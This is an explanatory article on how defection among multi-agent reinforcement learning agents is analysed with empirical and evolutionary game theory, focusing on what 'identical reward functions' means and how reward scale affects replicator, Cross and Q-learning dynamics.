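# Comparing defection among reinforcement learning agents: evolutionary and empirical game analysis and the requirement of identical reward functions

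## Learning agents, games and what it means for rewards to be identical

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each step, and gradually shifts its behaviour towards whatever earns more reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment, so each agent's reward depends partly on what the others do. Game theory studies situations of this kind, and researchers use its tools to analyse what the agents have learned. They measure how the learned behaviours fare against one another and write the results down as a small game. They often call some of these behaviours cooperation and others defection, terms taken from the study of social dilemmas, in which each party's interest conflicts with the group's.

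Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained pairs of agents to move about a grid and pick apples. Each apple earns one point, and new apples appear after a delay. Each agent can also fire a beam, and an agent that takes two hits drops out of play for a set time (25 steps in the version that *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) describes). Hitting the other agent earns no points directly. If one agent learns to knock the other out and then picks the apples alone, an observer will probably call this defection.

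Judging that the shooter defected requires comparing the two agents' rewards. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in *What counts as defection?* (2020) that an agent defects when it raises its own payoff while lowering the weighted sum of everyone's payoffs. In the apple game, this means weighing the shooter's gain against the victim's loss. An apple is worth one point to either agent, so adding their rewards seems harmless. But if the designer had given one agent ten points per apple and the other agent one, the same scene would produce quite different sums, though both agents might behave exactly as before. Turner remarked that one would want the reward functions to be identical in this kind of analysis.

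The observer also can't identify defection from the act of firing alone. In Harvest, a related game, apples grow back at a rate that depends on how many remain nearby, and a patch with none left never recovers. Agents there also learn to remove rivals with a beam. According to earlier work summarised in *Gossip Agents* (2026), this makes the apples last, because the agents still in play are few enough to live off the regrowth. Whether a shot harms the group depends on the payoffs, so they must be defined carefully.

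### Games, policies and payoffs

The simplest model in game theory is the normal-form game. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) defines it as a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a function for each player that assigns a numerical payoff to every combination of strategies. A game with two players and two strategies each fits into a table of four cells, with each player's payoff in each cell. A player may also randomise, for example by cooperating with probability 0.7. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy, and its payoff is the average over the possible outcomes.

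A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. Every finite game has at least one if players may randomise, but an equilibrium can be bad for every player. Vidal points out in *Learning in Multiagent Systems* that two players who change strategy together may both gain, so an equilibrium is guaranteed to be stable only against a change by a single player.

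A Markov game extends the normal-form game to tasks that take many steps, such as picking apples. It has a set of states, which in the apple game describe where each agent stands and which apples are ripe. At every step, all agents choose an action at once, such as moving forward, turning or firing. The state and the joint action determine the next state, possibly with an element of chance. An agent's reward function assigns it a number at each step, given the state and everyone's actions. An agent's policy gives the probability of each action for whatever the agent currently observes, which in the apple game is only a window of the grid around it.

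To compare policies one needs a single number for a whole course of play. The usual choice is the discounted sum of rewards,

Vᵢ = E[ rᵢ(s₀, a₀) + γ rᵢ(s₁, a₁) + γ² rᵢ(s₂, a₂) + … ],

where rᵢ is agent i's reward function, sₜ and aₜ are the state and the joint action at step t, and E stands for the average over all the chance involved. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Leibo and colleagues set it to 0.99 by default, so that an apple 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of an apple now. Vᵢ is agent i's payoff. Reward and payoff are easy to run together, since papers often use the words loosely, but a reward belongs to one step and a payoff belongs to a set of policies, one for each agent, played from a given start. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) draws the same line for any number of players, between a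 "per-timestep" reward function and the long-run total that each agent learns to maximise.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) explain in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* that a game with many steps can be turned into a normal-form game by making each strategy a complete plan for every situation that might arise. In a Markov game, a policy is such a plan. A table of all possible policies would be too large to fill in, but a researcher who has trained one peaceful policy and one aggressive policy can fill in a table with just those two.

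The agents in these experiments are usually independent learners. *Satisficing Paths and Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2021) uses the term for agents that observe the state, their own actions and their own rewards, but never the actions of the others. The apple gatherers see even less of the state. Each treats its rival as part of the environment, which keeps changing because the rival is learning too. Most importantly for the question of defection, an agent does not learn during training how many points the other has earned or what those points are worth. Researchers compare the two agents' rewards only later, when they analyse the results.

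### Four payoffs and three dilemmas

Suppose that each of two agents can either cooperate or defect. Researchers give the four payoffs that an agent may receive a letter each. R is the reward for mutual cooperation and P the punishment for mutual defection. T, the temptation, goes to an agent that defects against a cooperator, and S, the sucker's payoff, goes to the cooperator. Leibo and colleagues take from the sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache four inequalities that make such a game a social dilemma:

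1. R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. R > S: mutual cooperation beats being the lone cooperator.
3. 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation beats an even chance of exploiting and being exploited.
4. T > R or P > S (or both): an agent has a reason to defect.

The two halves of the fourth condition describe different motives for defecting, greed and fear. If T > R, an agent that expects the other to cooperate does better by defecting (greed). If P > S, an agent that expects the other to defect does better by defecting too (fear). Three well-known games differ in which of these motives are present.

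| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T > R) | Fear (P > S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | yes | no |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | no | yes |

Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers race towards each other. Each would prefer to drive on (defect) while the other swerves (cooperates), but a crash is the worst outcome for both, so an agent facing a sure defector should swerve. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other is certain to join, but the risk is being the only one who turns up. Without randomised strategies, Chicken has two equilibria, in each of which one agent defects and the other cooperates. The Stag Hunt also has two, one where both agents cooperate and one where both defect.

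The running example is the Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1, with payoffs in apples. Defecting earns 4 apples instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Because defecting earns one more apple whatever the other agent does, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, which gives each agent 1 apple, although mutual cooperation would give each 3.

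This notation assumes that swapping the two agents' actions swaps their payoffs. A two-by-two game has eight payoffs, two in each of its four cells, but the letters R, S, T and P supply only four values. Leibo and colleagues define each letter by equating a payoff to agent 1 with the corresponding payoff to agent 2. T, for instance, is both agent 1's payoff when it defects against a cooperating agent 2 and agent 2's payoff when it defects against a cooperating agent 1, so T has a single value only if those two payoffs are equal.

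The third inequality relies on the same assumption. As stated, it concerns one agent that has an even chance of receiving T or S. But T + S is also the two agents' combined payoff when only one defects, so the inequality can also mean that their combined payoff is highest when both cooperate. The two readings agree in the running example, where 6 exceeds 4 in both, because the agents' payoffs mirror each other. Without that symmetry, one reading can be true and the other false.

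### Two meanings of "identical reward functions"

A designer might give both gatherers the rule "one point for each apple that you pick" or the rule "one point for each apple that anybody picks". One could fairly say that the agents have identical reward functions in either case, but the two rules create very different games.

Under the rule about one's own apples, the agents are subject to the same rule and usually end up with different numbers. This is the idea of a symmetric game, in which every player has the same strategies and the same payoff rule, applied from that player's own position. For two players, Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026), in *Kant-Q*, write the condition as

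u₁(a, b) = u₂(b, a) for all strategies a and b,

where the first place in the brackets is agent 1's strategy and the second is agent 2's. If the agents trade strategies, they trade payoffs. The running example passes:

| Own apples | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell is agent 1's payoff. Agent 1 receives 4 in the lower left cell, and agent 2 receives 4 in the upper right.

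If every apple counts for both agents, they receive the same number whatever happens. Emmons and colleagues call a game of this kind common-payoff, and here the condition is u₁(a, b) = u₂(a, b), without the swap. Pooling the apples of the running example gives this table:

| Pooled apples | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 6, 6 | 4, 4 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 4, 4 | 2, 2 |

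The game is no longer a dilemma, because neither agent has any reason to defect. Defecting now reduces an agent's reward from 6 to 4 against a cooperator and from 4 to 2 against a defector.

The pooled game is also symmetric, but a common payoff does not guarantee symmetry. Emmons and colleagues give the example of two self-driving taxis, Auto and Mobile, which serve one group of people who want to go home and another who want to go to work. Auto has a permit only for the workplace and Mobile only for the residential area. Both taxis receive 2 if Auto drives to work and Mobile drives home, 0 if they do the reverse, and 1 if they go to the same place. The two taxis always receive the same payoff, but swapping their strategies can reduce it from 2 to 0. If both taxis hold both permits, either way of dividing the trips yields 2 and the game becomes symmetric.

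Turner's requirement makes sense only if "identical" reward functions are symmetric, meaning that an apple gained or lost enters each agent's payoff by the same rule. In a common-payoff game, all agents' payoffs rise and fall together, so no agent can gain at the group's expense. *What counts as defection?* states this as a theorem. Requiring common payoffs would therefore rule out defection in advance.

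The two meanings are easy to confuse. Vidal calls a game symmetric when both agents have the same strategies and "receive the same payoffs for the same actions". This is correct if it means that anyone who plays a against b receives the same amount, but a newcomer could well read it as describing a common-payoff game. The difference also matters in practice. *SocialJax* (2025), a collection of test environments, takes its examples of cooperative policies from agents trained on a common reward and its examples of defecting policies from agents trained on independent rewards in the same environments. Someone who knew only that the rewards were "identical" could not tell which sort of policy to expect.

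Symmetry also depends on how the two players' strategies are matched up. Wellman and colleagues use a standard example in which two people want to attend a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. They receive 3 and 2 if they go to Bach together, 2 and 3 if they go to Stravinsky together, and nothing if they go to different concerts. If the strategies are named after the composers, the game is asymmetric, because the person who prefers Bach gets more out of a Bach concert. If they are renamed "my favourite" and "your favourite", the game is symmetric. *Notions of Anonymity, Fairness and Symmetry for Finite Strategic-Form Games* (2013) uses the term "label-dependent" for definitions of symmetry that hold the names fixed. With trained agents, a researcher attaches the names "cooperate" and "defect" to policies, and the resulting table's symmetry depends on whether the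 names were attached in a comparable way for both agents.

### More than two agents

In larger groups there are more ways to trade places. Bharadwaj and colleagues call a game of n players symmetric if, for every reshuffling σ of the players,

u_σ(i)(b₁, …, bₙ) = uᵢ(b_σ(1), …, b_σ(n)),

which means that reshuffling the strategies reshuffles the payoffs in the same way. Suppose that agents 1, 2 and 3 play cooperate, defect, cooperate and receive 2, 5 and 2. If they then play defect, cooperate, cooperate, they must receive 5, 2 and 2. The literature has not always got this definition right. With three or more players a reshuffling can act on a list of strategies in two ways, as *Notions of Anonymity, Fairness and Symmetry for Finite Strategic-Form Games* explains, and *Structural Relations of Symmetry among Players in Strategic Games* (2017) notes that even John Nash's notation from 1951 allows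 two readings. For two players the problem disappears, because a swap is its own reverse.

Wellman and colleagues define symmetric games as a special case of anonymous games. A game is anonymous if all players have the same strategies available and each player's payoff depends on how many of the others play each strategy, but not on which ones. For example, a game with ten gatherers can be anonymous if each agent's harvest depends on how many rivals fire their beams but not on which rivals do. This holds even if agent 1 earns two points per apple and the others earn one. An anonymous game is symmetric if the payoff function is also the same for every player.

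Many groups are only partly symmetric. Suppose six of the ten gatherers are fast and four are slow. Fast agents are interchangeable with one another, as are slow agents, but a fast agent cannot trade places with a slow one. In a role-symmetric game, each player has a role, all players in a role have the same strategies and payoff rule, and payoffs depend only on how many players in each role choose each strategy. A game with a single role is symmetric in the ordinary sense. Any game is role-symmetric if every player has its own role, so the term is informative only when there are few roles. Teammates, like pairs, can receive identical payoffs without being interchangeable, so *DelAC* (2026), which deals with games between teams, defines "common-payoff within teams" and "team-symmetric" as separate properties.

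### Why the same reward rule can give different payoffs

Even if a designer applies the same reward rule to every agent, such as one point for each apple the agent itself picks, the payoff table may not be symmetric, because payoffs depend on more than the reward function. Yongacoglu and colleagues give sufficient conditions for a Markov game to be symmetric. All agents must have the same actions and the same discount factor. If agents swap actions, their rewards must also swap (the paper uses costs, which is equivalent). The next state may depend on which actions the agents took, but not on which agent took each one. They prove that under these conditions, any two agents that follow the same policy receive the same payoff from any given state.

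Agents with identical reward functions can rank the same two courses of action in opposite order if they discount future rewards differently. Suppose one agent has γ = 0.99, another has γ = 0.9, and both can choose between 2 apples now and 5 apples in ten steps' time. This is roughly the choice between picking fruit and spending time driving off a rival. The agent with γ = 0.99 values the 5 apples at about 4.5, so it waits. The agent with γ = 0.9 values them at about 1.7, so it takes the 2 apples now.

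The condition on states also matters, though some definitions omit it. Bharadwaj and colleagues give all agents one discount factor and require only that the rewards be symmetric in every state. This is enough for their learning method, which compares only situations in which all agents act alike, but not for a table that also has cells in which one agent defects alone. Suppose the running example gives the reward at each step, and the apples die out for good whenever agent 1 defects alone but keep growing when agent 2 does. The rewards are still symmetric in every state, but with γ = 0.9, agent 1 can earn 4 points in total by always defecting against a cooperator, while agent 2 can earn 40.

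Unequal abilities have much the same effect. An agent that moves faster or sees farther than its rival will pick more apples, even if both have the same reward rule and, in any ordinary sense, the same policy.

Starting positions raise a subtler problem, because the state in the apple game records where each agent stands. Suppose agent 1 is right next to an apple and agent 2 is far from any. Agent 1 earns a point by stepping forward, but agent 2 would earn nothing by doing the same. Swapping their actions therefore doesn't swap their rewards, so the game fails the test that Bharadwaj and colleagues and Yongacoglu and colleagues apply state by state, even though both agents are subject to the same rule. Applying the rule from each agent's own position requires swapping their places as well as their actions. For a game like this, it seems better to look for symmetry in the table of whole policies.

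The game of choosing policies can be symmetric under surprisingly mild conditions. Agents cannot occupy the same spot, but Emmons and colleagues observe that they only need the same chances of starting in each place. They extend the idea to agents of different types. If all agents must choose a policy before learning which will be fast and which slow, and each is equally likely to be either, the game is fully symmetric. They call this the veil of ignorance, after a similar device in the philosophy of John Rawls and John Harsanyi. The symmetry holds only for payoffs averaged over the random assignment of places or types. Once one agent is known to be the fast one, the payoffs differ again. If the experimenter always places agent 1 beside the apples, there is no random assignment to average over, and the payoff measured for agent 1's policy includes the value of its starting place.

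## How evolutionary game theory models learning agents

A payoff table lists what each policy earns against every other, but not which policies a group of learning agents will end up using. Evolutionary game theory provides equations for that. Biologists developed it to explain how types of behaviour spread or die out among animals, and economists and computer scientists later found that the same equations describe some forms of reinforcement learning. The equations can describe either a population whose make-up changes while each agent's strategy stays fixed, or a single agent that gradually changes its own probabilities of choosing each action. The mathematics is nearly the same in both cases, but only the first requires different agents' rewards to be comparable.

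### The replicator equation

Imagine a very large population of apple gatherers, each of which always cooperates or always defects. Chance pairs them up again and again, and they multiply at a rate equal to their average payoff. If Nᵢ agents use strategy i, and strategy i earns fᵢ on average, then Nᵢ grows at the rate Nᵢfᵢ. The whole population N grows at the rate N f̄, where f̄ is the average payoff of all agents. Strategy i's share of the population is xᵢ = Nᵢ/N. A ratio grows at the growth rate of its numerator minus that of its denominator, so

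dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄).

This is the replicator equation. A strategy gains share when it earns more than the average and loses share when it earns less. A strategy that nobody uses stays unused, because its xᵢ is zero.

In the running example (R = 3, S = 0, T = 4, P = 1), let x be the share of cooperators. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability x, so it earns 3x on average. A defector earns 4x + (1 − x), which is 3x + 1. Defectors therefore earn exactly 1 apple more than cooperators at every mix. The average payoff is 2x + 1, and the equation becomes

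dx/dt = x(3x − 2x − 1) = −x(1 − x).

In the solution, the ratio of cooperators to defectors shrinks by a factor of e ≈ 2.72 in each unit of time. A population that starts with 90% cooperators, a ratio of 9 to 1, falls to 50% after ln 9 ≈ 2.2 time units and to 10% after another 2.2. The average harvest drops from 2.8 apples to 2 and then to 1.2, even though defectors do better than cooperators at every moment.

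Populations evolve differently in the other two dilemmas. With the Chicken payoffs given earlier, cooperators earn 2x + 1 and defectors earn 4x. These are equal at x = 1/2, and the rarer strategy does better, so the population settles at half cooperators and half defectors. In the Stag Hunt, cooperators earn 4x and defectors earn 2x + 1. These are also equal at x = 1/2, but the more common strategy does better. A population that starts just above 50% cooperators therefore ends up all hunting stags, while one that starts just below ends up all hunting hares.

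Biologists also wanted to know which strategies, once common, can keep newcomers out. Write f(p, q) for the payoff of strategy p against strategy q, where either may be mixed. A strategy p is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy q,

1. f(p, p) ≥ f(q, p), and
2. if those two payoffs are equal, f(p, q) > f(q, q).

The first condition means that a rare mutant does no better against the residents than they do against one another. If it does equally well, the second condition requires that residents do better against mutants than mutants do against themselves. Defection is stable in the running example because a mutant that cooperates with probability c earns only 1 − c against defectors, who earn 1 against one another. Cooperation fails the first condition because a defector earns 4 against cooperators, who earn only 3 against one another. In Chicken, every strategy earns 2 against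 the half-and-half mix, so the mix is stable only because it meets the second condition. For example, it earns 0.5 against a pure defector, while two defectors earn nothing from each other.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning* (Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues, 2015), a survey of the field, explains that every evolutionarily stable strategy is a Nash equilibrium, and that a population that starts close enough to such a strategy moves towards it under the replicator equation. A stable strategy can still be a poor one, however. In the running example, the only stable strategy gives a pair of agents the smallest total harvest.

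Both the equation and the definition assume a symmetric game, because f(p, q) depends only on the two strategies and not on which player uses them. If some gatherers earned two points per apple and others one, f(p, q) would have no single value.

### Selection and imitation compare different agents' payoffs

The replicator equation ranks strategies by comparing the payoffs of the different agents that use them. This causes no problem in biology, where payoff means number of offspring and every agent's offspring count equally in the next generation. Reinforcement learning has no such common unit, because a reward is whatever number the designer chooses.

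Software agents can copy one another's strategies instead of reproducing. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) describes a process in which an agent picks another at random and, if the other has earned more, adopts its strategy at a rate proportional to the difference. Agents using strategy j pick agents using strategy i with frequency xⱼxᵢ, so the net flow from j to i is xⱼxᵢ(fᵢ − fⱼ). Summing the flows from all other strategies gives xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄), which is the replicator equation again.

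The direction in which the population moves depends on whether agents compare payoffs in the same units. Suppose they read one another's payoffs from a log that records cooperators' harvests in fifths of an apple but defectors' harvests in whole apples. If the agents overlook this difference, cooperators' payoffs look five times too large, appearing as 15x against 3x + 1 for defectors. Cooperators then seem to earn more whenever x exceeds 1/12, so a population that starts with 10% cooperators will move towards full cooperation, although each agent would still earn one more apple by defecting. An observer unaware that the agents had misread the log might conclude that the population had overcome the dilemma.

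Some training methods include a step of this kind. Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024), in *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*, point to population-based training, in which agents first learn by themselves and an outer loop then copies the few most successful policies. If the agents had different reward functions, the outer loop could copy agents whose reward functions give higher scores rather than agents that play well.

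### How one learner comes to follow the same equation

An independent learner cannot observe other agents' payoffs, so the replicator equation has to be derived for it in another way. In 1973, the economist John Cross proposed one of the simplest learning rules. An agent chooses action i with probability π(i) and receives a reward r between 0 and 1. It then raises the probability of action i by r(1 − π(i)) and lowers the probability of every other action j by rπ(j). These changes are proportional to the reward, so a reward of zero leaves the probabilities unchanged.

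To find the average change in π(i), one adds up the ways in which it can change. With probability π(i) the agent takes action i, earns rᵢ on average, and raises π(i) by rᵢ(1 − π(i)). With probability π(j) it takes some other action j, earns rⱼ on average, and lowers π(i) by rⱼπ(i). Together these give

average change in π(i) = π(i) [ rᵢ − Σⱼ π(j) rⱼ ].

The sum is the agent's average reward under its current policy, so the right-hand side is the replicator equation with probabilities in place of population shares.

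Suppose two such agents play the running example, each cooperating with probability 0.5. Cross's rule needs rewards between 0 and 1, so divide all payoffs by 4. Four outcomes are equally likely:

| This agent | Other agent | Reward | Change in this agent's probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | 0.75 | +0.375 |
| cooperates | defects | 0 | 0 |
| defects | cooperates | 1 | −0.5 |
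| defects | defects | 0.25 | −0.125 |

The average change is −0.0625. The formula gives the same value, because cooperating earns 0.375 on average, the agent's overall average is 0.5, and 0.5 × (0.375 − 0.5) = −0.0625. The equation describes only the average change, so in any one round the agent may well move towards cooperation, as it does after a round of mutual cooperation.

If the agent takes much smaller steps, many rounds pass before its policy changes noticeably, and the luck of single rounds evens out. Börgers and Sarin proved that the learning process converges to the replicator dynamics in the limit of continuous time (*Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, 1997). Bloembergen and colleagues checked this in simulation with updates a thousandth of the normal size. From various starting points in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and a zero-sum game, the policies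 of two learners closely followed the paths the equation predicts.

The expression inside the square brackets now compares what an agent's action i earns with what its own policy earns on average, so no other agent's reward appears. If the designer had divided this agent's payoffs by 8 instead of 4, both terms would be half as large, and the agent would move in the same direction at half the speed. A unit error can still mislead the agent if it affects only one of its actions, for instance if its reward is five times too large whenever it cooperates. Such an error changes the agent's own incentives and doesn't involve a comparison with other agents.

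Cross's rule belongs to a wider family of learning rules. Tuyls and Nowé (2005), in *Evolutionary game theory and multi-agent reinforcement learning*, treat a related rule called "reward–inaction", in which success makes an action more likely and failure leaves the probabilities unchanged. Other learners keep a running total of each action's payoffs and choose each action with probability proportional to e raised to its total. In the running example, defection's total grows by 1 more than cooperation's in each unit of time, so the odds of cooperating shrink by a factor of e, exactly as the share of cooperators did above. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2016), in *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization*, study a broad class of learners that use cumulative payoffs in this way. They show that several properties of the replicator dynamics carry over, including the disappearance of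 any strategy that always earns less than another, so cooperation in the running example dies out under every rule in this class.

### Separate payoffs for separate learners

When two agents learn at once, each needs its own equation. Let x list agent 1's probabilities and y agent 2's. Let the matrix A hold agent 1's payoffs and B agent 2's, with a row for each of agent 1's actions and a column for each of agent 2's. Then

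dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [ (Ay)ᵢ − xᵀAy ],

dyⱼ/dt = yⱼ [ (xᵀB)ⱼ − xᵀBy ].

(Ay)ᵢ is agent 1's expected payoff from action i against agent 2's current policy, and xᵀAy is agent 1's current average payoff. The second line contains the same quantities for agent 2. The equations also describe two populations, such as fast and slow gatherers, in which each fast agent interacts with a slow agent but competes for population share only with other fast agents.

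Each agent's behaviour affects the other's rewards, but each equation includes only one agent's payoffs and compares them within that agent's population. The game therefore need not be symmetric. It is symmetric only when B is A with rows and columns exchanged. If the two agents also start with the same policy, their policies stay identical to each other, and the two equations reduce to the single-population equation. Under some conditions, researchers can study an asymmetric game by analysing two symmetric ones.

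Multiplying agent 2's rewards by five makes it learn five times as fast and changes nothing else in its equation. In the running example, its cooperation then falls from 90% to 50% in 0.44 time units instead of 2.2, and both agents still end up defecting. In a game with several equilibria, however, learning speed can determine which one the agents reach.

Chicken is a good illustration, because it also shows that one population and two can behave differently. If x and y are now the two agents' probabilities of cooperating, the equations are

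dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2y) and dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − 2x).

A single population settles at 50% cooperation. Two agents that both start at 80% cooperation also drift towards 50% if they are exactly alike, but with even the slightest difference between them, one ends up always defecting and the other always cooperating. If agent 1's rewards are multiplied by five, it learns faster and drops below 50% while agent 2 is still well above. From then on, agent 1 does better by defecting and agent 2 by cooperating. If both agents instead start at 20%, agent 1 is the first to rise above 50%, so it becomes the cooperator and agent 2 the defector. Although the two agents have the same choices and rank the outcomes in the same order, which of them ends up defecting depends on the units of their rewards and on where they started.

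### Why scale matters more to a Q-learner

Q-learning is one of the best-known reinforcement learning methods. In a game without changing states, the agent keeps an estimate Qᵢ of the reward for each action. It moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards each new reward, so that on average

dQᵢ/dt = α(rᵢ − Qᵢ).

It then has to turn the estimates into a policy. If it always took the action with the highest estimate, it would stop finding out about the others. A common solution is the Boltzmann rule, which chooses action i with probability

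xᵢ = e^(Qᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(Qⱼ/τ).

When the temperature τ is high, the agent explores almost at random, and when it is low, the agent nearly always takes the action that looks best.

The policy's equation of motion follows in two steps. Differentiating the logarithm of the Boltzmann rule shows that xᵢ grows in proportion to how much faster Qᵢ rises than the average estimate, divided by τ. The same rule also allows one to replace the estimates themselves, because Qᵢ equals τ ln xᵢ plus a term that is the same for every action. The result is

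dxᵢ/dt = (α/τ) xᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) − α xᵢ (ln xᵢ − Σⱼ xⱼ ln xⱼ),

where r̄ is the agent's average reward. Bloembergen and colleagues credit Karl Tuyls and co-workers with this equation, published in 2003. Its first part is the replicator equation. The second comes from exploration and pushes the policy back towards an even mix, much as mutation keeps rare types alive in a population.

These two forces balance when rᵢ − τ ln xᵢ is the same for every action. With two actions, the odds of one against the other are e^(gap/τ), where the gap is the difference between their rewards. Economists call this balance a quantal response equilibrium. In the running example, defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating, so at temperature 1 the agent cooperates with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 27%. If its rewards are five times as large, the gap is 5 and the probability is 1/(1 + e⁵), or about 0.7%. Raising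 the temperature to 5 would bring it back to 27%, because the probability depends only on the ratio of the gap to the temperature.

Scale therefore affects the policy a Q-learner settles on, whereas it changed only the speed of a Cross learner. A Q-learner's estimates are averages, so the gap between them stops growing once they are accurate. The size of that gap relative to the temperature then permanently fixes the policy. A gap between running totals would keep growing and eventually outweigh any fixed temperature.

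Suppose two Q-learners play the running example at temperature 1 and only agent 1's rewards are multiplied by five. Agent 1 cooperates 0.7% of the time and harvests about 1.80 apples per round, while agent 2 cooperates 27% of the time and harvests about 0.75. The difference in behaviour is real, but it is weak evidence that the agents have different aims, even though agent 1 looks like a ruthless agent exploiting a fairly trusting one. Both face the same choices over the same apples, and a designer could remove the difference by adjusting one agent's temperature.

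Reward scale also affects whether learning is guaranteed to converge. In *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics*, Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023) give each agent its own payoff function and temperature. They prove that N agents converge to a unique quantal response equilibrium if every temperature exceeds δ(N − 1), where δ is the most that any agent's reward for a given action can change when one other agent switches action. In the running example δ is 3, since a switch by the other agent changes the harvest from 0 to 3 or from 1 to 4, so temperatures above 3 suffice. At temperature 3 an agent cooperates about 42% of the time, which is close to choosing at random. Multiplying one agent's rewards by five raises δ to 15 and the required temperature for both agents to 15, at which the agent with unchanged rewards cooperates 48% of the time. The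 condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the running example has a single equilibrium at any temperature. Hussain and colleagues also find games in which agents that never converge earn more in total than they would at the equilibrium.

Some models give each agent its own payoffs but put all agents on the same scale. In *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks*, Hussain and Belardinelli (2024) draw the payoffs of connected agents at random, ranging from uncorrelated to exactly opposed. They find that stability depends on how many neighbours an agent has and not on the total number of agents. All payoffs come from a distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and all agents have the same temperature. It is an open question how far the result would hold if some agents' rewards were typically five times as large as others'.

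### Revision protocols beyond the replicator

A revision protocol is a rule for how agents switch strategies. Imitation is one, and it leads to the replicator equation. A drawback is that a strategy nobody uses can never appear, since there is nobody to copy. Zhang, Stella and Barreiro Gomez (2025), in *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics*, build learning agents on protocols without this limitation. One of them goes back to George Brown and John von Neumann. It considers only actions that earn more than the current average, and shifts probability towards each of them by the amount of its excess:

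dxᵢ/dt = [fᵢ − f̄]₊ − xᵢ Σⱼ [fⱼ − f̄]₊,

where [ ]₊ turns negative numbers into zero.

In the running example, defection's payoff exceeds the average by x, the share of cooperators, and cooperation's payoff never exceeds it. Under the Brown–von Neumann rule, the share of cooperators therefore changes at the rate −x². It falls from 90% to 50% in about 0.9 time units, faster than under the replicator equation, but cooperation takes longer to die out once it is rare. The two rules differ most for a population made up entirely of cooperators, which stays that way forever under the replicator equation but begins to defect at once under the Brown–von Neumann rule.

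A learner can't observe these averages directly, so Zhang and colleagues have it store its most recent rewards and use them to estimate what each action earns. They prove that two such learners follow the intended equation if their memory is large enough and their steps are small enough. The method is useful in zero-sum games, where the replicator dynamics circle the equilibrium without reaching it. Researchers usually address this by averaging the policy over time, but the average adapts slowly when the game changes. In a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors whose stakes shifted every 3,000 steps, the Brown–von Neumann dynamics soon began approaching each new equilibrium, while the averaged replicator dynamics lagged further behind. The method gives each player its own payoff matrix, so players need not share a payoff rule. Each learner compares its own recent rewards with one another, and rescaling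 them changes only how fast it learns.

### Large populations and changing environments

With thousands of learners, writing one equation for each becomes impractical. Hu, Leung and colleagues (2020), in *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games*, instead track how policies are distributed across the population. If every learner with cooperation probability x shifts its policy at the velocity v(x, t), the density p of learners at x obeys

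∂p/∂t = −∂(pv)/∂x.

This equation also describes a fluid flowing along a line. In the running example, each Cross learner moves at a velocity proportional to −x(1 − x), whatever the others do, so the whole distribution moves towards defection. The replicator equation tracks only how many agents use each strategy, but this equation can distinguish a population in which all agents cooperate half the time from one in which half of them always do. Hu and colleagues report that it describes simulations well even with only 1,000 agents.

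The equation requires one payoff rule for all agents, so any two with the same policy must receive the same reward. Agents must also use the same learning method with the same fixed settings. These requirements ensure that agents at the same x move at the same velocity, and are not meant for comparing one agent's gain with another's. If the velocities differed, x alone would no longer determine what happens next. One could keep a separate density for each type of agent, as the two-population equations keep a separate share for each population, but with many types the model would no longer be simple.

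Bouteiller and colleagues directly simulated populations of 200,000 learners. At every step, each agent played once against a random partner and then adjusted its policy. Some populations consisted of policy-gradient learners, which move their policy in whatever direction most increases their own payoff. Others used learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), in which an agent also predicts how its partner will learn and tries to influence that learning. In the Stag Hunt, the policy-gradient population ended up hunting hares, while the LOLA population hunted stags. In Hawk-Dove (also called Chicken), both kinds of population split into agents that nearly always fought and agents that nearly always yielded, in proportions that matched the mixed equilibrium. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, policy-gradient learners formed three specialised groups, whereas LOLA learners all adopted the even mix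 of moves.

According to the paper, the averages came out close to equilibrium because the agents were paired at random. If the same two agents had always met in Hawk-Dove, each pair would have ended up with one hawk and one dove, like the two learners in Chicken above. All 200,000 agents shared one payoff matrix, which made the computation fast. Policy-gradient learners do not need a shared matrix, because each uses only its own payoff. A LOLA agent needs the other agent's payoff function to predict that agent's next learning step. If the other agent's rewards were five times as large, the predicted step would be five times as long, so LOLA agents are sensitive to each other's reward scale even though they do not add their payoffs together.

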